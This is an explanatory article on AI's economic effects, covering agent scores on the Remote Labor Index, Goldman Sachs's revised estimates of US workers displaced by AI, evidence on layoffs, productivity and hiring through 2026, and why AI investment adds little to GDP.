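The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and the index measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models. Nobody has rated these projects on O*NET's scale, but many probably involve work above level 4.

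In the 2023 report, assuming AI could handle tasks up to difficulty level 6 nearly doubled the estimated productivity gain. This suggests that better models would move the gain toward the upper end of Goldman's range, if firms adopt them as quickly as the baseline assumes.

The results also count against Acemoglu's 2024 comments on AI progress. He doubted that more data and computing power would improve AI models quickly, and said there was no clear measure of whether a model had become twice as good at open-ended tasks. The index is one such measure, and the best score on it rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

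But a higher score doesn't show that using AI is worth the money. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the professional has to start again whenever the attempt fails. With a success rate of 2.5%, using AI takes almost 12 hours on average, longer than working without it. At 41.3%, it takes about eight hours, which saves around a fifth of the time, before counting the price of the software. These hours are invented, but they show that better models can make a task worth automating even when the share of time saved is much smaller than the success rate.

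Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher whose group produced the computer vision study behind Acemoglu's 23%, described other obstacles to adoption in a Goldman Sachs podcast, *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, recorded in June 2026 and released on 2 July. An AI system may be able to do a task only if it has the right information, which in a doctor's office quickly comes to include private medical records. Building a system accurate enough for the job may then cost more than it saves. Thompson compared AI with a spreadsheet, which does only a few things but does them so reliably that nobody checks its multiplication. AI can attempt far more, but firms find it harder to hand over a step in a process without checking the results. He expected large businesses to automate well before small ones, and adoption to take much longer than the improvement in the models.

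Neither side has changed its central estimate much. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong still thought AI could automate 25% of work hours. In the podcast, Briggs repeated his baseline of a 15% productivity gain after full adoption. In June, Lichtenberg reported Acemoglu's estimate as a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with AI profitably automating around 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%.

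Acemoglu's explanation has shifted somewhat toward adoption. He told Goldman Sachs that employers lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the models, something like a Microsoft Office for AI. The exception was software engineering, where the models were already capable and users knew how to check their work. He expected AI to cause some net job losses within five years, but fewer than 2% to 4%. He expected larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing in replacing workers rather than helping them do new things. The biggest uncertainty he named was robotics, because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

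## Revised job estimates and the economic record in 2025 and 2026

On the podcast in which Acemoglu predicted job losses below 2% to 4%, Briggs said that AI would displace about 9% of US workers. These estimates are closer than they look, because Acemoglu meant the net fall in employment within five years, while Briggs counted everyone who would have to leave a job over about ten years, including people who soon find another. Briggs had put the figure at 6–7% a year earlier, and he raised it without changing how much he expected AI to add to productivity.

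### The 6–7% estimate

Briggs and Sarah Dong published the lower figure in August 2025. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gives a baseline of 6–7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. Briggs and Dong expected unemployment to be about half a percentage point above its trend during the transition.

Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quoted the Goldman Sachs economists' explanation of their method. They took the 15% gain in labor productivity that they expected from full adoption and applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses. Their result implies that 0.4% to 0.5% of workers lose their jobs for every 1% that technology adds to productivity.

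Unlike the 2025 estimate, the 7% that Briggs and Kodnani reported in March 2023 was the share of jobs in which AI could do at least half of the weighted tasks. That share would rise at once if a new model could do twice as many tasks, but the 2025 estimate would change only if Briggs and Dong raised the 15% or revised the historical relationship.

The two results are similar, but this is only weak evidence for either. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), recorded in July, Briggs said the bank's productivity forecasts had "always assumed a 6-7% displacement rate". The 15% figure therefore already depended partly on an assumption about displacement, and applying the historical relationship to it produced roughly the same share of workers.

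Briggs and Dong also examined more than 800 occupations, considering factors such as how repetitive the tasks are and how serious a mistake would be. They put programmers, accountants and customer service staff among the most at risk, and radiologists and clergy among the least. If the whole economy adopted the uses of AI that existed in mid-2025, and employers cut staff in proportion to the efficiency gains, 2.5% of US employment would be at risk. More than half of the 6–7% therefore depends on uses that were not yet established.

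### How 6–7% became 9%

In June 2026, Briggs raised the estimate to about 9%, or 15 million workers. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) attributed the increase to a new method, which counts the "flow" of workers out of jobs instead of the "stock" of unemployed people. If 100 people lose their jobs to software in January and 60 of them have new ones by June, the stock in June is 40 people, but the flow since January is 100.

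The new method assumes that each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth adds 0.5 to 0.6 points to the rate of job destruction over the next two years:

- 15 × 0.5 = 7.5% of workers
- 15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers

Nine percent is thus the top of the range, and by October Briggs was writing "up to 9%". The increase doesn't show that he had come to see AI as a bigger threat to jobs. He kept the productivity gain at 15%, although in the 2023 scenarios assuming more displaced workers also raised that gain. Keeping it unchanged makes sense if the extra workers are people whom the old method missed.

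The PYMNTS headline described AI as "eliminating" 15 million jobs, a new form of the confusion of 2023. The article reported that Briggs also expected AI to create new jobs in the long run.

| Date | US workers displaced | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | about 0.5 points |
| January 2026 | 6–7% | 0.6 points at the peak |
| June 2026 | about 9% | under 1 point in any year |
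| October 2026 | up to 9% | larger in a downturn |

### Why the speed matters

The effect on unemployment looks small because Briggs spreads the losses over about ten years. If 9% of workers lose their jobs over a decade and each spends a year looking for another, the unemployment rate is 0.9 percentage points higher. In July 2025, when he assumed 7% would lose their jobs, he said that a transition of one to three years would add 2 to 2.5 points. By the same arithmetic, that estimate is right for a three-year transition, but a one-year transition would add about 7 points.

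Briggs told Goldman Sachs that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Displacing 15 million workers over ten years means 1.5 million a year, so job creation would have to rise by 5% to absorb them. That seems manageable, provided the new jobs suit the displaced workers.

Some early evidence comes from Pierfrancesco Mei, another Goldman economist, who studied workers who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that these workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people.

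Mei found effects of similar size in earlier waves of technology, using data going back to 1979. In those waves, displaced workers' real earnings also grew more slowly for years afterwards. It is too early to know whether that will happen again. But in the 2023 baseline, most displaced workers moved into jobs that were only slightly less productive, which looks optimistic given Mei's results.

### Layoffs that wait for a recession

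Briggs's next study, dated 22 October 2026, casts doubt on the even spread over ten years. He looked at the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that this share held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Companies seem to put off automating until a slowdown pushes them to cut costs.

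Employment in 25 occupations that past technology had disrupted fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point the national unemployment rate rose. If a recession took unemployment from 4% to 7%, an occupation of 100,000 people would lose about 12,000 more jobs than it otherwise would have. Briggs also compared industries and found that a technology-driven productivity gain raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national rate was already rising.

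Four episodes are a small sample, and factories lay off machine operators in a recession whether or not they have new machines. The fact that these jobs did not return is better evidence of automation than the initial fall, though moving production abroad could also explain why some of them did not.

If the pattern holds for AI, the estimate of less than one point a year is too low for recession years. If half of the 9% lost their jobs during two recession years and each took a year to find work, AI would add more than two points to the unemployment rate in each of those years, on top of the recession's own effect. Briggs acknowledged the danger, writing that AI "could well amplify the broader business cycle".

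He estimated separately that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. That figure represents positions employers never fill, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures and say that 12% of workers will lose their jobs.

Goldman's US outlook for 2027, published on 15 November, forecasts no recession, growth of 2.4%, and one more year of low hiring and low firing "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, noted that the four-week average of new unemployment claims was then the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, the government reported that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One bad month is not a recession, but Briggs's study makes it more significant.

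### The record so far

In March 2025, Briggs and Dong found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours or pay. Confino (2025) added in *Here's when AI will launch a decade-long cycle of economic growth* that job postings had slipped in the service industries most exposed to automation. Briggs and Dong got the same overall result in August, when 9.3% of US firms said they had used generative AI in production in the previous two weeks. But unemployment among people in their twenties in tech-exposed occupations had risen by almost 3 percentage points since the start of the year.

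A year after the first of those studies, Ronnie Walker, a senior US economist at Goldman, still found no economy-wide link between AI adoption and productivity, although some companies reported gains of around 30% in customer support and software development. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only 10% of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had quantified AI's effect in any specific use, and 1% had quantified its effect on earnings. Companies with disappointing results had little reason to report them, so the 30% figure is probably too high for firms in general. Walker also found that the link between AI adoption and employment was small and statistically insignificant.

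In the spring, Goldman's economists began estimating how many jobs had already been lost to AI. In April, Fortune (2026) reported their estimate as a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month, and in June, Fortune (2026) reported about 11,000. The economists inferred these losses from a regression, a statistical estimate of how employment varies with AI's influence, rather than counting them directly. Even 16,000 a month is under 200,000 a year, in an economy that destroys 29 million jobs annually.

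The result changed in October, when Hatzius wrote that, outside manufacturing, US industries in which more firms used AI now had significantly weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. This is the strongest evidence so far that the effect has spread beyond tech, but it is a correlation between industries. Some of the heaviest users, such as computing firms, had over-hired during the pandemic and might have shrunk anyway. The differences are statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance, but that does not show how many jobs are involved.

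Announced layoffs have moved in the opposite direction. Dong and Briggs's tracker of 1 December 2026 counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, including only about 1,200 in October. US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September. Weaker employment with few AI layoffs is consistent with companies adjusting mostly by hiring fewer people. Researchers at Stanford found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

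The tracker also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centers had risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, set this beside the 208,000 layoffs but rightly warned that the two figures are not comparable. The layoff count excludes hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave empty, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. He reported no change to the 9% or the 15%. But Dong's tone had shifted. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quoted her as writing that AI's effect on the labor market had "become increasingly visible in recent months".

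By then 25% of US workplaces were using AI, up from 9.3%. Adoption grew more slowly than these figures suggest, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function.

Researchers outside Goldman have found much the same as the bank did before October. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, judged the effects on jobs "small and somewhat mixed" and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported in November that output per worker was rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrank.

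*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. That is half a percent of jobs for each percent of productivity, close to the ratio Briggs uses, although the executives were predicting the net change in their own staff. Spread over three years, the expected productivity gain is about a third of the 1.5 points a year in Goldman's 2023 baseline.

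### Why AI investment adds so little to GDP

Building data centers for AI could raise GDP long before the software makes anyone more productive. Hatzius disagreed with the many commentators who credited this spending with much of US growth in 2025. According to Gizmodo, he told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to that year's growth, mainly because so much of the equipment is imported.

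Statisticians calculate GDP from what people, companies and governments spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* put imported parts at roughly 75% of the cost of a data center. At that share, a $10 billion data center adds $10 billion to investment and $7.5 billion to imports, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes chips and servers made in other countries, not because imports make the US poorer.

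The December tracker put annual investment in AI hardware $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. That is an average increase of about $175 billion a year. If a quarter of it went to American producers, it added about $44 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP. This is a rough calculation that ignores price changes, but it lands close to Goldman's own figures. Walker expected a net effect of 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), which accompanied a September conversation between Hatzius and his colleague Sharmin Mossavar-Rahmani, gave about 0.1. (The bank's 2023 forecast that AI would add 0.1 points in 2027 concerned productivity, so the match is a coincidence.)

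Not everyone accepts this. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimated that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to officially measured growth in 2025, and that the true contribution was 0.6 points because the government undercounts investment in computer equipment. Either figure is a small part of total growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) pointed out that the national accounts have no separate category for AI, so economists have to decide which investment and imports to count.

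### Hatzius's outlook and his critics

In a note to clients on 26 October 2026, Hatzius wrote that the AI boom's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. He still expected investment to rise, but growth depends on how much spending increases each year. If spending goes from $400 billion to $600 billion and then to $700 billion, the second increase adds half as much as the first.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reported the bank's estimate that gains in AI shares had led Americans to spend more, adding the equivalent of 0.25% of GDP over the past year. That is more than the 0.1 points from investment, and it could reverse quickly if the shares kept falling. Hatzius also attributed a rise in long-term interest rates to AI borrowing and government deficits. If it lasted, the rise would reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6%.

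He nevertheless expected the investment to "ultimately pay off in terms of higher productivity and economywide profits". Part of that payoff would come from disrupting the labor market, which he said would hurt the economy in the near term. But in September he had said that his best guess for unemployment in ten years was "not going to be that different" from the current 4.1%. Mei's findings don't contradict this, since unemployment can return to 4.1% while many of the people who lost their jobs earn less than they used to.

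Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote two days before Hatzius's note that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500. He also saw no gain from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity.

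This doesn't refute Goldman's forecast, because Goldman never predicted that the productivity gains would start before 2027. Profits are also an imperfect test, since competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Slok's more serious concern was that ordinary companies were starting to treat AI as a cost to control and might struggle to turn even cheap AI into higher revenue. He was not a pessimist, though, and a month later Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, found him more optimistic than Kotlikoff himself.

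Goldman's Jim Covello, who was already skeptical of AI's payoff in 2024, argued in Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that the economics of AI had become more questionable since then, because neither the companies buying AI nor those building it had shown a return.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who called AI a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay, dispute that a wave of layoffs is coming. Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat (the core task) is shrinking as AI does more of it, while the bun (checking and supervising the AI) is growing. On this view, low layoffs in 2026 are expected, whereas Goldman's economists think the layoffs have been delayed.

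Briggs and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagree less than their forecasts suggest, because Briggs's estimates leave out the kind of AI that might cause the unemployment Amodei described. Amodei had predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Briggs compared displacing 9% of workers to the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which treats AI as a fairly normal technology. He said in July 2025 that his estimates did not allow for artificial general intelligence, and that he had no strong view on how close it was.
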